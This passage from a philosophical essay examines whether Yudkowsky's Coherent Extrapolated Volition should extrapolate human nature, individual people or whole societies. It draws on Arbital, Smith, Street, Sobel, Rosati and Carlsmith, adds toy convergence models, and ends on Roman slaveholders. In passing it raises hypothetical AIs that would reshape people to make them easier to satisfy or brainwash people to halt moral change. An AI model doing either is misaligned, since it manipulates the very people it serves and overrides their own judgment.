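Yudkowsky illustrates human values as a utility function with 245 terms, though he doesn't think people really run on utility functions, and the number is only for illustration. If programmers gave an AI ten principles, they would at most transfer rough copies of ten terms, and the AI would disregard the other 235. People who propose such lists don't notice what is missing, because they and everyone they talk to share an emotional psychology that fills the gaps. Human nature is therefore very important to CEV, since an AI that lacked the shared drives would go wrong for everybody. Yudkowsky concludes from this that the AI must look at human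 minds rather than a list, but he doesn't say that it should look only at what those minds share.

Yudkowsky also thinks it quite unlikely that his gradual work on moral questions will eventually lead to one grand theory that is the same for everyone. He expects that people will have to find the answer by making decisions. This is a problem for the view that the AI's first job is to derive an ethical theory from human nature. Defenders of that view could reply that they are looking for a shared procedure for deciding, not a theory, but two people with the same procedure can still make different decisions and reach different answers.

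### Predicting a population

In his answer to the tenth question, Yudkowsky says that the AI is extrapolating a population, not any one individual. He adds that if people want only emergency help from the AI, it could act on a "statistical aggregate" of humankind, and very crude models of individuals might be enough to get some of this right. He would like to know that his own choices had played a part, because it would give him a sense of participation, but he guesses that CEV could work without that.

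It is often easier to predict a group than any of its members. Suppose that person $i$, once extrapolated, would approve of some measure with probability $p_i$, and that these uncertainties are independent of one another. The standard deviation of the share of $N$ people who would approve is

$$\sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i(1-p_i)} \;\le\; \frac{1}{2\sqrt{N}}$$

Even if each person's answer were as unpredictable as a coin toss, the AI could predict the share of people giving each answer almost exactly. For the six billion people alive in 2004, the typical error would be less than a thousandth of a percentage point.

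In an earlier answer about whether simulated people would be conscious, Yudkowsky imagines an AI that is 99 percent confident that between 78 and 82 percent of people would agree on something. He made up these figures, but independent doubts about individuals could not produce a range that wide. It would have to come from doubts that affect many people at once, such as whether a certain argument would catch on, and culture is an obvious source of such doubts.

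A population has religions and laws as well as a common biology, and these can move many of the $p_i$ in the same direction, so "population" does not mean the same thing as "species". Yudkowsky also explains how the tenth answer fits with the first. He describes a detailed extrapolation of individual minds and their interactions because that is what he wants the AI to approximate. The statistics are a way of estimating the result, much as a pollster interviews a thousand voters to estimate how everyone will vote.

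### Arguments and memes

The individual minds in this account include their culture. According to Yudkowsky, CEV passes through the human psychology of decision-making, including emotion, moral argument and "the memes we argue together", meaning ideas that spread from person to person. He sums this up as everything that changes our choices. This is hard to reconcile with independence by input, the claim that cultural facts never enter the procedure.

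Yudkowsky also wants coherent extrapolated volition to continue humanity's moral growth. Our moral ideas have improved greatly over the last few thousand years, he says, and people who are not very old can remember when black Americans had to ride at the back of the bus. The AI should extrapolate this growth until it finds which ordinary practices of today will look like crimes. His candidates include sending children to school and buying mass-manufactured tools. He expects the future to shock us, as the America of 2000 would have shocked Americans in 1800. Extending moral growth requires knowing how far it has already gone, which is a fact about society.

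In his explanation of convergence, Yudkowsky writes that humanity's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) may change as humanity grows up and makes more decisions. If CEV depended only on human nature, those decisions would not change it.

So he supports the mild form of the society view. He doesn't claim that two cultures would keep opposed values after full reflection, and he allows CEV to exclude some ways of spreading ideas as not worth extrapolating. He does say that a bird chirping outside the programmers' window, or a few lines in a webcomic, might have a huge effect on the destiny of the species, and he began thinking about volitional models when he read Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*. But these influences act on the people who write the procedure, and therefore affect $E$ and $A$. They give no reason to think that everyone else's reading habits would change the result.

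### The generic human as a fallback

Yudkowsky's wording comes closest to the species view in a passage about what to do if CEV fails, which follows his discussion of the worry that most people might be selfish even after extrapolation. He says that programmers must not steer a running CEV but may switch it off. They could then extrapolate from "an idealized generic human", perhaps with an initial push toward altruism or a more spiritual philosophy. They could also extrapolate an imaginary civilisation of genetically diverse people who are all unusually nice.

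Yudkowsky would allow the programmers about three tries. Choosing among three options gives them $\log_2 3 \approx 1.6$ bits of influence over the future, while choosing among sixteen would give them 4. Programmers who kept trying solutions until they liked one would be doing what he calls gerrymandering, which means choosing the rule to get the result.

This passage makes it hard to read the generic human as the default, because if the first attempt had already extrapolated a generic human, the fallback would just repeat it. The fallback also makes sense only if a generic human could turn out less selfish than actual people, since their selfishness is what it is meant to remedy. The obvious difference between the two is that ordinary CEV starts from real people. A supporter of the species view might stress the word "idealized" and say that the fallback differs in how much it corrects people,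 but ordinary CEV already idealises everyone it extrapolates.

The fallback is one item in a hurried list that ends with an ellipsis, so its wording may not mean much. It also doesn't prove that the two bases must give different answers. Yudkowsky could have believed that a generic human would probably want what humanity wants, and still have preferred to ask humanity first. But he could not have believed that asking humanity just means asking a generic human.

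### Advice from al-Qaeda

People sometimes asked Yudkowsky what would happen if al-Qaeda programmers wrote an AI. He first answers that they would make a technical mistake and fill the solar system with tiny copies of the Qur'an. He then imagines extraordinary terrorists who could solve the technical problems. They still have the usual al-Qaeda morals, but they know they are not wise and fear that some error of their own will ruin the future of Islam.

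In Yudkowsky's story, one of the terrorists asks what advice would stop even an atheistic American Jew who was writing a superintelligence from ruining the future of Islam. Another suggests telling him to study the Qur'an and put it into practice, but he would never take that advice. The terrorists need advice that could correct fundamental errors a person doesn't know he is making. If they find it, the best way to persuade the atheist to take it would be to point out that he would want them to follow the same advice.

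Yudkowsky then puts himself in the atheist's place. He thinks the terrorists would tell him not to trust his present self, and to extrapolate an Eliezer who knew more, thought faster and had grown up further with humanity. They would still fear that his mistakes had affected him too deeply, so they would tell him to include the whole world, since they could not get him to include only Muslims. Because only about a quarter of the world is Muslim, they would want him to extrapolate to medium distance, where they expect everyone to accept Islam. Neither side knows what to do about long distance, so both leave that decision to humanity's medium-distance volitions.

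In the story, a devout terrorist and an atheist end up building the same AI because both would run $A(v_1, \dots, v_N)$ on the same $N$ people. The result would be the same even if the two builders' own volitions were completely opposed, so the story doesn't support the species view. Everybody's culture still affects the result through their volitions, but the builder's culture gets no extra influence.

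The terrorists' second piece of advice counts against the idea that every starting point leads to the same place. If it did, they would lose nothing by letting the atheist extrapolate only himself. They ask him to include the world because they think his starting point might still influence him after extrapolation. This protection works only if the world contains people who don't share his mistakes. If everyone alive had grown up in the same dystopia, including everyone would not correct the mistakes it had taught them all.

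So the argument requires only a procedure that each side could accept, not a shared answer. Even this much agreement depends on generous assumptions. The terrorists accept the procedure because they expect it to vindicate Islam, and Yudkowsky accepts it expecting a different result. Later in the essay he says that he would not want the terrorists to learn in advance that everyone ends up an atheist, because they would be tempted to interfere. He also assumes that both sides are equally cautious and have equal respect for advice that doesn't mention one's own name or party. A believer who thought that revelation should never depend on what unbelievers want would reject the procedure. Yudkowsky admits that he doesn't know whether even two very cautious projects would have something to fight over.

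### A quickly dated essay

The essay first appeared on a wiki under the title "Collective Volition". Yudkowsky (2004) announced it in *Update to Friendly AI theory*, joking that if he heard no objections before the Singularity, he would assume the entire human species was happy for him to go ahead. In the essay, he wrote that its information was current to May 2004 and would not be badly out of date until late June, when he planned to have an unexpected insight. According to a later insertion, the insight took two days.

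When Yudkowsky made the remark, he no longer insisted on including his rules about coherence and influence in the initial dynamic. This change slightly weakens the evidence from his definition of coherence but doesn't affect the answers about modelling individual minds, though critics can use the remark to dismiss any passage they dislike. He also says the text is still close to right, but adds that he may scrap the whole idea in 2005.

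A few days later, on the SL4 mailing list, a forum for discussing superhuman AI, Michael Roy Ames described collective volition as data that an AI would use to find out what humans want. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Re: Collective Volition*, replied that the AI would not treat it as data. He wanted the AI to treat its own decisions as an approximation to what extrapolated humankind would decide. An AI that merely tried to satisfy people's utility functions, he argued, might change the people to make them easier to satisfy.

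Yudkowsky asks what humankind would "decide" rather than what it would "want" because people don't have tidy utility functions to copy. They also make choices that are hard to describe in those terms, such as whether to look for the best option or one that is good enough. So he regards a human as a decision process that produces preferences. Of everything he wrote in 2004, this sounds most like the shared decision procedure that proponents of the species view want to extract. But he doesn't say that all humans are the same decision process. If Ines and Marta treat arguments differently, their decision processes differ.

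Two early critics also took individual people as the starting point. Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, thought that the proposal, with some confusions removed, was close to his own plan to combine the happiness of all humans by a formula. He doubted that the volitions would converge, because the AI could predict only a range of possible futures and there might be no single volition that held across all of them. *Iterated Collective Volition Extrapolation*, posted to SL4 in August 2005, supposes that minds of superhuman intelligence reach one of a few stable end points, and that a person's environment helps determine which one. If so, society would have a large effect on the result of the extrapolation.

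### Whose computation morality is

In August 2008 Yudkowsky published several posts about what moral words mean. *Morality as Fixed Computation*, one of these posts, argues that a moral question, like an arithmetic problem, has an answer even when people get it wrong. In discussion he described morality as real and objective, but not universal.

"Not universal" could mean that standards differ between species or between people. The parable *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* is about species. The pebble sorters devote their lives to sorting pebbles into heaps, and all agree that nothing matters more than making the correct heaps, though none can say what makes a heap correct. Yudkowsky supposes this agreement, so we can't tell from the parable whether each species has one morality or whether humans agree about what matters most.

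In *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement*, Yudkowsky assigns the computation to a particular person, calling Bob's "morality_Bob". But he thinks it's too simple to say that Sally, who disagrees with Bob about abortion, is only making a claim about morality_Bob. He says that if the two were unrealistically sophisticated, they would argue about what most humans ought to find persuasive, and Sally would add that she doesn't think her opinion makes her a psychopath by common human standards.

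This is compatible with both the individual view and the species view. Each person has their own computation, and people who argue assume that their computations are much the same. If Sally and Bob were wrong about that, they would be using the same words to ask slightly different questions. In his 2008 essay on the psychological unity of humankind, Yudkowsky gives a reason to think that people are usually right about it. But the claim that "most humans" share a computation is a guess about how they would respond to argument, and it could be true of one moral question and false of another.

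The word "fixed" has also caused confusion, and Arbital later explained it with the example of six apples on a table. A pill that makes people see seven apples doesn't change how many there are. Even if a different history had given humans brains that worked out something other than counting, there would still be six apples. Arbital applies this to "right" with the example of a pill that makes someone want to kill people, which would not make killing right. By the same reasoning, a regime that had brought us up to admire informers would not have made informing right.

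A person who believes this can truthfully say that morality doesn't depend on society. But if the regime's own subjects built the AI and it scanned their minds, it would work out what those minds would conclude, and nothing in the fixed computation guarantees that ours would conclude the same. The pill example makes morality independent of society only from the point of view of someone who already has a particular mind. It doesn't make CEV's output the same in every society, so it provides neither independence by input nor independence by convergence.

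In *Reply to Two Visions Of Heritage*, written in late 2008, Yudkowsky denied that he wanted programmers to give an AI their own values. He wanted them to do something closer to "superpose the possible reflective equilibria of the whole human species". A reflective equilibrium is the point at which a person's principles and judgments settle. "The whole human species" could mean human nature or everyone alive, but everyone alive seems more likely because he is contrasting it with a handful of programmers. He also writes of possible equilibria in the plural, which would be strange if he thought human nature had only one.

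### The Arbital account

The Arbital page on CEV is the clearest about the base. It says that the AI starts from all the people who currently exist, and that a complete list of good things would have to come from analysing human minds. It also says that it seems unlikely that every human embodies the same implicit moral questions, so two people might expect their extrapolated volitions to disagree. This is closer to a plain denial of the species view than anything in the 2004 essay.

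To explain why Alice and Bob should agree to CEV, Arbital compares them to two physicists, Millikan and Nannikan, who disagree about the mass of the electron by a factor of a million. Neither would let the other program his figure into an AI, and both would dislike a compromise halfway between. But they could agree to have the AI reason well from the evidence and to accept its conclusion. As in the al-Qaeda story, each accepts a method that he expects to favour him.

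The comparison is imperfect because Alice and Bob may both be right about what they would want, whereas at least one of the physicists must be wrong about the electron's mass. Arbital therefore gives Alice and Bob a different reason to agree. Before anyone knows the results, Alice can't persuade Carol that the AI should follow Alice's volition instead of Bob's, unless Carol expects Alice's to be closer to her own. Extrapolating everyone is an obvious alternative that all of them could accept, and they need one only because their volitions may differ.

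Yudkowsky did change parts of the proposal between 2004 and the Arbital pages. In 2004 he wrote as though CEV would guide the first superintelligence. Arbital recommends it only for a later AI, after a more limited one has dealt with the immediate danger. The fallback also no longer uses a generic human. If CEV for everyone gives a terrible result, the AI again starts with all existing humans, but leaves out any decision processes that would not care about others if they had unchecked power. In a 2023 note, Yudkowsky accepts an objection to one way of bargaining between volitions and adds that CEV probably wasn't a good thing for unenhanced humans to attempt anyway.

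It is less clear whether he changed his mind about society. Arbital's summary omits "had grown up farther together", but he may just have been simplifying, because the page introduces its three directions of extrapolation as applying to a single person. Arbital does reject one way of bringing society in, which is for the AI to simply predict what a civilisation will think in a thousand years. By then, people might have altered their own brains and accidentally left themselves in permanent bliss. The AI must count only changes that come from learning facts, hearing more arguments or gaining self-knowledge.

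Arbital applies this to the ancient Greeks, who might have told a superintelligence to arrange glorious deaths in battle. It suggests that if they had given it CEV and looked at the resulting future before running it, they might have been horrified to find no such deaths there. This assumes that Greeks who knew more and had thought for longer would have stopped wanting to die gloriously. Arbital gives no argument for that, and a Spartan might have listened to every objection and still wanted to die in battle.

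## Whether reflection removes differences in starting point

A Spartan who still wants to die in battle after hearing every objection is a problem for CEV only if people like him would never change their minds. If reflection eventually leads every normal human to the same values, an AI would get the same answer by extrapolating Ines, Marta, the Spartan, a Finn or a template of the human mind. Upbringing would affect only how people reached those values. The species view and the individual view would still disagree about why the answer has authority, but the AI would act the same way under both.

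If reflection doesn't remove differences in starting point, the choice of extrapolation base matters a great deal. Defenders of the species view would have to keep culture and individual traits out of the input, and supporters of the individual view would have to accept a result that depends on who happens to be alive. Two people might reach different results under the same procedure, and even one person's results might vary with the order in which she hears the arguments or with which of several reasonable procedures the AI uses.

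### Three toy models

Three small models illustrate different ways reflection could affect a starting point. Their rules are invented, so they are not evidence about people.

Suppose a scale from 0 to 1 measures how much weight someone gives to strangers. Let $x$ be a person's present position and $n$ the position that human nature favours, if there is one. In a model of steady pull, each round of reflection moves the person a fifth of the way toward $n$:

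$$x' = 0.8x + 0.2n$$

If two people start as far apart as possible, at 0 and 1, and each round of reflection shrinks the gap between them by a fifth, they are $0.8^{20} \approx 0.01$ apart after 20 rounds. This is the simplest form of independence by convergence, with culture setting $x$ and human nature setting $n$. But after five rounds about a third of the gap remains, so an AI that stopped there would still be acting partly on people's upbringing. The result also requires everyone to have the same $n$. If reflection pulled Marta toward 0.3 and Ines toward 0.7, they would end up 0.4 apart even if they had started at the same point.

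In a model of majority rule, $x$ is the share of a large community that holds some view. In each round, everyone asks three people at random and adopts the opinion of the majority. The chance that at least two of the three hold the view is $x^3 + 3x^2(1-x)$, which simplifies to

$$x' = 3x^2 - 2x^3$$

If 40 percent hold the view at the start, the share falls to 35 percent, then 28, 20 and 10, and is below 1 percent by the sixth round. If 60 percent hold it at the start, the share rises in the same way until nearly everybody agrees. In this model of path dependence, both communities end in almost complete agreement. This matters for CEV because someone who studied only one of them might conclude that reflection had found the answer.

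The last model returns to steady pull but lets each person $i$ choose how much weight $w_i$ to give to the old value:

$$x' = w_i x + (1 - w_i)n$$

This represents second-order wishes like Marta's exemption for her family. Someone who sets $w_i$ to 1 never moves. Someone who sets it to 0.99 converges on $n$, but needs about 460 rounds to close 99 percent of the original distance, compared with about 21 rounds at 0.8. If a society taught its children to set $w_i$ to 1 for respect toward the founders, that respect would survive any amount of reflection, so the society would have affected the result.

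Reflection could steadily pull views toward the same answer from any starting point on some questions, and work more like majority rule on others, with the outcome depending on which view starts with the most support. The arguments for and against convergence are largely about which pattern is common.

### Reasons to expect agreement

Michael Smith makes one of the strongest claims for convergence in *The Moral Problem* (1994). He argues that what we have reason to do in a situation is what we would want ourselves to do there if we were fully rational. A fully rational person has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones and deliberates correctly. Correct deliberation includes adjusting one's desires until they form a more coherent and unified set.

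Smith's view has much in common with Railton's and Lewis's, but he adds that fully rational people would all want the same thing done in the same circumstances. He thinks this is already part of our concept of a reason. If your fully rational wishes differed from mine only because we began with different desires, our reasons would depend on an arbitrary fact about each of us, which Smith thinks would undermine their authority. His view allows for differences of taste, because whether someone prefers beer or wine can count as part of the circumstances. Defenders of the species view handle the example of Fred's diamonds in much the same way.

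Smith cites as evidence the tendency of moral argument to produce agreement. He points out that people once disagreed just as stubbornly about slavery, democracy and the rights of women and workers, and that argument helped to settle those disputes. This is some evidence for convergence, but these societies traded with one another, fought one another and read one another's books, so a view that had won in one country was more likely to win in the next. The evidence would be stronger if isolated societies had reached the same conclusion through reflection.

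Even if people assume whenever they argue about reasons that fully rational people would converge, they could be wrong. Smith accepts this, and thinks that without such convergence there are no reasons of the kind we take ourselves to be discussing. An AI running CEV therefore could not treat the assumption as a prediction about the people whose volition it extrapolates.

Yudkowsky wrote in 2004 that if some chain of moral logic would persuade anyone who heard it with an open mind, CEV would find it on the next round, but he didn't think this would happen. He expected coherence because CEV has a clause for each of several causes of disagreement. People may disagree because they have made different guesses about a matter of fact, or because some of them have solved a problem badly. They may be acting on impulses that would matter less to them if they were the people they wished they were,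 or they may have made decisions that they wouldn't want their volitions to include.

Many actual disputes look like this. Two farmers who disagree about a dam because one expects it to flood the valley may agree once they know whether it will. But correct information can also produce a disagreement. Two neighbours might both support a new road until they learn that it will run past one house and raise the value of the other. Better thinking can also either reduce or increase disagreement. When Ines and Marta made their principles more consistent, they moved further apart, though both would satisfy Smith's demand for a more unified set of desires.

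Yudkowsky also argued that affections add up while hatreds cancel. He compared love to the photons in a laser, which can all share one state, and hatred to particles that exclude one another. One problem with this argument is that most people can share a hatred. Another is that people who love everyone can want incompatible things for them. Out of love, a missionary may want to save every soul, and an atheist may want to free everyone from the fear of hell.

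These are much better reasons to expect agreement about urgent and simple matters than about ideals. Yudkowsky guesses that people's medium-distance volitions are more likely to converge where a need is more obvious. The missionary and the atheist would both want the AI to stop a plague. That may be enough for the limited emergency help that Yudkowsky thought CEV might provide, but the species view is supposed to provide a full set of principles for important decisions.

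### Eccentrics who make no mistake

Sharon Street's *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) argues against the idea that rationality alone would lead everyone to the same values. The title refers to Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future as most of us do, except that he doesn't mind what happens to him on any future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over slight pain on Wednesday, even though he knows the agony will hurt just as much on a Tuesday. Parfit thought such a man would be irrational.

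Street calls characters of this sort "ideally coherent eccentrics". They have all the facts, their values are perfectly consistent, and they value something the rest of us find bizarre or appalling. She thinks that what a person has reason to do depends on that person's own values and what follows from them. If the man's indifference fits with everything else he values, he has made no mistake for more thought to correct.

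She also explains why this seems hard to accept. We tend to imagine the man as an ordinary person with one strange preference, and an ordinary person would not be coherent in this way. He would dread Tuesday as it came closer, or regret his choice while in pain. A man who was consistently indifferent would have to differ from us in many other ways, and Street thinks that once we picture him fully, we should be less sure that he is wrong.

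If Street is right, Smith's convergence can't come from rationality alone. The species view could still be true, because it only requires normal humans to converge. Its defenders may say that an eccentric as strange as Street's is not a normal human, and they can accept that a paperclip maximiser would keep its goal after unlimited reflection. But wherever two normal people could coherently hold opposite values, human nature would have to make them converge, because rationality wouldn't.

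How many such values exist depends partly on the details of what people value. Street's eccentrics are extreme because philosophers want clear cases, but two coherent people can disagree just by weighing fairness and loyalty a little differently. In another essay, on how far human hearts differ, Joe Carlsmith worries that small differences might become large when people systematise their values and have the power to pursue them fully. For example, two people who want roughly the same things for a village might disagree greatly about what to do with a galaxy.

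### Whether one mind can compare every life

The arguments so far assume that a fully informed version of a person would reach some verdict. *Morality as Fixed Computation* quotes a comment by the philosopher Toby Ord, who summarised Yudkowsky's metaethics as the view that "I should X" means that I would attempt to X if I were fully informed. Yudkowsky took this as a sign that he needed to explain himself again. But CEV still relies on a better informed self, and philosophers have doubted whether one such self could have all the information it needs.

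David Sobel raises this problem in "Full Information Accounts of Well-Being" (1994). To find out which life would be best for you, your informed self has to know what each possible life is like to live. Some experiences are hard to appreciate from a description, so the informed self might have to live the lives one after another. But earlier lives would affect how it experienced later ones. Sobel mentions an Amish woman who doesn't know what other options society offers her. Nobody could experience her life as she does while remembering ten years as a nightclub singer.

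The informed self could forget each life before starting the next, then recover all the memories at the end. Sobel doubts that this would produce a reliable judge. Each life would come with its own opinions about what makes a life good, and suddenly remembering so many conflicting opinions might overwhelm the informed self. It might also see your ordinary life much as you would see life after severe brain damage, and conclude that you would be better off dead.

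Connie Rosati develops a related objection in "Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good" (1995). What you think of a life depends on your character as well as on the facts. A shy person and a sociable one could both experience a year in a crowded household and form opposite opinions of it without either being mistaken. Someone able to take in every possible life would need capacities that no actual person has, and the theory doesn't specify what character she would have. If she has your character, she may be unable to appreciate some of the lives, but if we change it, she may no longer be a good guide to what is good for you.

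For CEV, these objections make it harder to treat more information as a neutral improvement. A woman raised in an Amish village and her twin, raised in Chicago, could each learn the facts about the other's life, but each would learn them as someone already shaped by her own upbringing. The AI would have to decide whether to simulate the Amish twin learning about Chicago, the Chicago twin learning about the village, or a third person who has forgotten both lives. Each choice could lead to a different ranking of the two lives.

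The objections are less serious for choices that don't require a complete comparison of possible lives. Nobody has to live every possible life to know that a famine is bad for the people in it. People who emigrate at thirty can say something useful about both countries, even though they experienced the second with memories of the first. So Sobel and Rosati give much stronger reasons to doubt that the extrapolated twins would agree on the best kind of life than to doubt that they would agree on what to prevent.

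### The order of arguments

Marcello Herreshoff raised a more direct objection in a comment on Yudkowsky's 2008 metaethics posts. He suggested that there is no particular reason to expect extrapolation to be coherent, because small effects can grow. The order in which you hear arguments, and your mood at the time, "could influence which of the arguments you came to trust". Once you trust an argument, you judge later ones partly by whether they agree with it.

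The toy models show when the order of arguments would matter. Suppose half of a community accepts some view. Argument A would add a tenth of the community to that share, and argument B would remove a tenth. The community hears one argument, goes through one round of majority rule, and then hears the other. If A comes first, the share rises from 50 percent to 60, then to about 65, and B brings it back to 55. From there it climbs to nearly 100. If B comes first, the share falls to 40 and then 35, A raises it to 45, and it then declines to nearly zero, even though everyone has heard the same two arguments. In a model of steady pull, the order would also make a difference at first, but the difference would disappear.

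Even if an AI makes sure that people eventually hear every argument, it still has to know whether the arguments they hear first keep an advantage. In some subjects they probably don't. Students who learn algebra before geometry usually end up with the same mathematics as students who learn geometry first, because they can check their answers. Moral reflection offers fewer such checks, at least if no standard exists apart from what people would conclude.

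If people reflected alone, differences in mood would largely average out across a population, as would other independent uncertainties about individuals. The effects of a school curriculum would not, because it gives a whole generation the arguments in the same order.

Growing up together could undo that averaging, because an accident that changes a few influential minds early on can change everyone's. Any procedure with enough social interaction to make people kinder may also include the kind that entrenches views that happened to spread early.

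In *On the limits of idealized values*, Joe Carlsmith (2021) extends the worry about the order of arguments to the choice of procedure. He examines the theory that what is valuable for you depends on what an idealised version of you would value, and asks which idealisation counts. We can't pick the one that preserves your true values, because the theory defines your true values by the result of the idealisation. We also can't identify your values first and check the result against them, because people are too complicated for that.

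One of Carlsmith's examples is a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but reliably turns its readers into egoists. You are an altruist, and you learn that it would convert you too. If your idealisation includes reading the novel, you end up as an egoist who thinks it enlightened you, and if not, you remain an altruist who is glad to have avoided brainwashing. Carlsmith points out that in both cases you would approve of the process that shaped you. Later approval is therefore a weak test, since a process that turned you into a paperclip maximiser could also pass it.

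Carlsmith also imagines "Galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe's ideal world consists of intricate patterns of light bouncing between tiny machines. It probably isn't conscious, and his best explanation of its appeal is that it is a bit like happiness. Ordinary Joe could create that world or one full of happy puppies, and Galaxy Joe assures him that choosing the puppies would be a terrible mistake. By hypothesis, Joe would agree if he went through the same process, but he can't tell from this whether the process would discover something or just turn him into someone else.

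Carlsmith objects to treating one idealised self as an authority that already exists and only needs to be computed. His argument doesn't prove that reflection diverges. He allows that many procedures might give roughly the same answer, and that even if they don't, his idealised selves may have a good deal in common. Hardly any of them would want to fill the universe with helium or spend their lives eating bricks. Supporters of CEV who expect one answer have to explain why divergent cases are rare, and the available reasons mostly explain why people would reject the same things.

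### What an AI could do about disagreement

In the discussion of Herreshoff's comment, Yudkowsky answered that an AI should act where coherence exists, and only there. He had already described this idea in some detail in the 2004 essay, where he says that a young AI must not guess if the extrapolation becomes too chaotic. It should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down in a controlled way.

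Yudkowsky illustrates the difference between acting and preventing with cheesecake. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that our very distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. He doesn't think this justifies getting people to fill their lives with cheesecake now, but it probably does justify stopping anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. An AI following this rule could be useful even if people's positive ideals never converged.

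People seem to have some coherent preferences for the AI to find, because they already prefer some things to others and keep many of those preferences when they think. Even someone who denies having coherent preferences will object if a stranger empties his bank account. Some critics reply that there may be nothing coherent to find, in which case CEV would do nothing. That seems too pessimistic, but if it happened, people would still have their own judgment and be no worse off than before.

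But acting only on agreement doesn't stop the state of society from affecting the result. In both the community that started at 40 percent and the one that started at 60, the AI would find nearly unanimous volitions, with little spread or muddle. It would act with confidence in both, but do opposite things.

A stricter rule could detect the influence of a shared culture. The AI could extrapolate people as they would have been under many different upbringings, and act only on wishes that appear in all the results:

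$$\text{act on } m \text{ only if } E(n, c, g_i) \text{ supports } m \text{ for nearly every } i \text{ and every } c \in C$$

Here $C$ is a set of possible human cultures. This rule, which Yudkowsky did not propose, would remove the influence of any difference among those cultures, but the designers would have to choose the set. If they included every culture that a tyrant could impose, very little might survive the test. Excluding the worst ones would bring back the problem of deciding which societies are normal. The rule would also give a veto to people who never existed, although the aim is to respect the wishes of people who do.

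If an AI does nothing when extrapolated people disagree, it preserves whatever arrangement the society already had. For example, if it takes no position on inheritance, the existing law stays in force and existing owners keep their land. That may be better than imposing a rule on people who would reject it.

Where results spread, Yudkowsky would have the AI keep options open and wait for people to decide. He hoped that CEV might give humanity breathing space to grow up, and that people's direct votes would count for more as their decisions came closer to their volitions. Waiting leaves room for people to change their minds in ways the AI didn't predict, but just as much room for their society to influence them, because they would decide with the schools, friends and newspapers they have. Some options also expire, so an AI that kept open the choice to revive a dying language would have to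 record the last speakers before anyone had agreed that this was worth doing.

Yudkowsky also considered letting the AI try more than one procedure. If extrapolating to medium distance with a long-distance veto did not produce coherence, the AI would try one other order of evaluation, then give up if that also failed. He deliberately let the AI vary only how far it extrapolated and which of the two orders it used. It could look only for coherence, had to accept a satisfactory answer rather than search for the best one, and could not force people to agree. A "Last Judge" with the power to stop the AI would check that the answer made sense.

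These limits prevent programmers from trying procedures until one gives the answer they like, but still allow a bias toward whichever order lets shared convictions survive. If a whole society shared a false belief and a wish like Marta's to protect it, applying the wish first would preserve their agreement, while correcting the belief first might lead them to disagree. An AI that stopped at the first coherent answer could then choose the order that gave the society the most influence.

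One commenter compares extrapolation to a valley that looks smooth from a distance but has many small hollows in its floor. People might agree on a direction as they become moderately wiser, then settle in different hollows as they become much wiser. If so, CEV would be more useful as a rough direction than as a destination, and the AI should stop extrapolating before people's answers diverge. Stopping early fits Yudkowsky's caution about extrapolating over a long distance, but it increases the risk that reflection won't yet have removed the effects of upbringing.

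Another response is to let people choose among procedures. Carlsmith ends up close to this. He imagines ghostly versions of himself who can explore all of space and time, build institutions and found civilisations before they report back. He would listen to them with respect, particularly early on, but lose confidence as they became harder to understand. On his account, they are possible advisers, and he decides how far to defer to them. That decision helps determine what his values are, so he can't get it right by consulting another adviser.

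People could reflect in small steps, approving each one before taking the next. The early steps would be easy, since most people would trust a version of themselves who had slept well and wasn't afraid of being attacked. Later steps would involve harder choices, such as how much weight to give simple principles when they conflict with strong intuitions. For a group, even early steps can shift the balance of power, since whoever gains most from better information or faster thinking will have more influence over what comes next. People would also judge each step by the standards they had at the time, so the starting society would affect the first choices directly and later choices through the earlier ones.

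Some people accept that reflection may not remove differences in starting point. A commenter on LessWrong imagines a thousand copies of a thoughtful person living together in comfort and debating what an AI should do until a large majority agrees on a plan. Slightly different versions of the experiment would probably lead to different plans, but the commenter would be happy with one drawn at random from all those the copies might have chosen. The commenter gives up the claim that reflection leads to one result and says instead that any of the likely results would be good.

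The reply is sensible if the range really is good, but we can only judge that by our present standards. The thousand copies all had the same person's upbringing. Copies of a contented official in a dystopia might also produce many different plans and be happy with any of them, and we might think every one was terrible.

Lukas Gloor, a philosopher who has written about moral uncertainty, argues that only someone whose values are still largely unformed has nothing to lose by relying on convergence. He is responding to the argument that nobody loses anything if convergence fails, because then no outcome was the right one. A person with firm convictions could lose something by handing them over to a procedure that might end anywhere. If Marta let an AI extrapolate her values without her exemption, and it turned out that nothing had required her to become impartial, she would still have lost her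 loyalty to her brother.

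## What the views imply for ancient Rome and other slaveholding societies

A Roman slaveholder who let an AI extrapolate his values would risk losing them, as Marta would, though most people today would be glad if he did. If CEV depends only on human nature, an AI would get the same result from extrapolating first-century Romans as from extrapolating us, and most of us would expect that result to exclude slavery. If CEV depends on individual minds or on society, Rome's CEV could include slavery.

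### An exchange about Roman values

In *Don’t leave your fingerprints on the future*, Nate Soares argued that no modern society should fix its present values permanently. He asked anyone who doesn't see why this would be a tragedy to imagine that the Romans had done it 2,000 years ago. A commenter replied that it wouldn't have been a tragedy for a Roman. Another disagreed, saying that Roman values "aren't stable under reflection", so a Roman who made them permanent would be like a five-year-old making a binding choice of career. The second commenter would have been happy to lock in extrapolated Roman values, because they probably wouldn't differ much from anyone else's. But the commenter admitted that this argument was handwavy and that convergence raised extremely hard problems.

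A third participant suspected that this claim was inferred from the fact that modern Romans don't share the values of ancient Romans. But historical change is very unlike a person reflecting. If one country conquers another, the descendants of the conquered may hold the conquerors' values a hundred years later, and this is no evidence of what their ancestors would have concluded by thinking. The second commenter answered that the claim had been about the CEV of ancient Rome, not about modern Romans. The third still expected people from different periods and cultures to have quite different extrapolated values, unless someone had sneaked motivated reasoning into the extrapolator so that it always produced modern Western liberal ones.

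Somebody else argued that if a society lasts long enough, either the Roman who locked in his values will regret it, or his successors will, or the AI will have to brainwash everyone to prevent moral progress. This is a good reason not to lock in values, but it doesn't show that the Roman's values were unstable under reflection, since his successors might regret his choice only because a conqueror had taught them to.

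Participants in the thread then discussed whether living people share a CEV, and a defender of the species view proposed extracting a common human template. Nobody returned to why a particular Roman supported slavery, although whether reflection would change his mind depends on his reasons.

### Natural inferiority

Suppose Lucius owns a farm and forty slaves in first-century Italy. He might think that slaves are naturally inferior or that no society can do without them. He might like the income, or value rank and honour for their own sake. A real slaveholder probably had several of these reasons at once.

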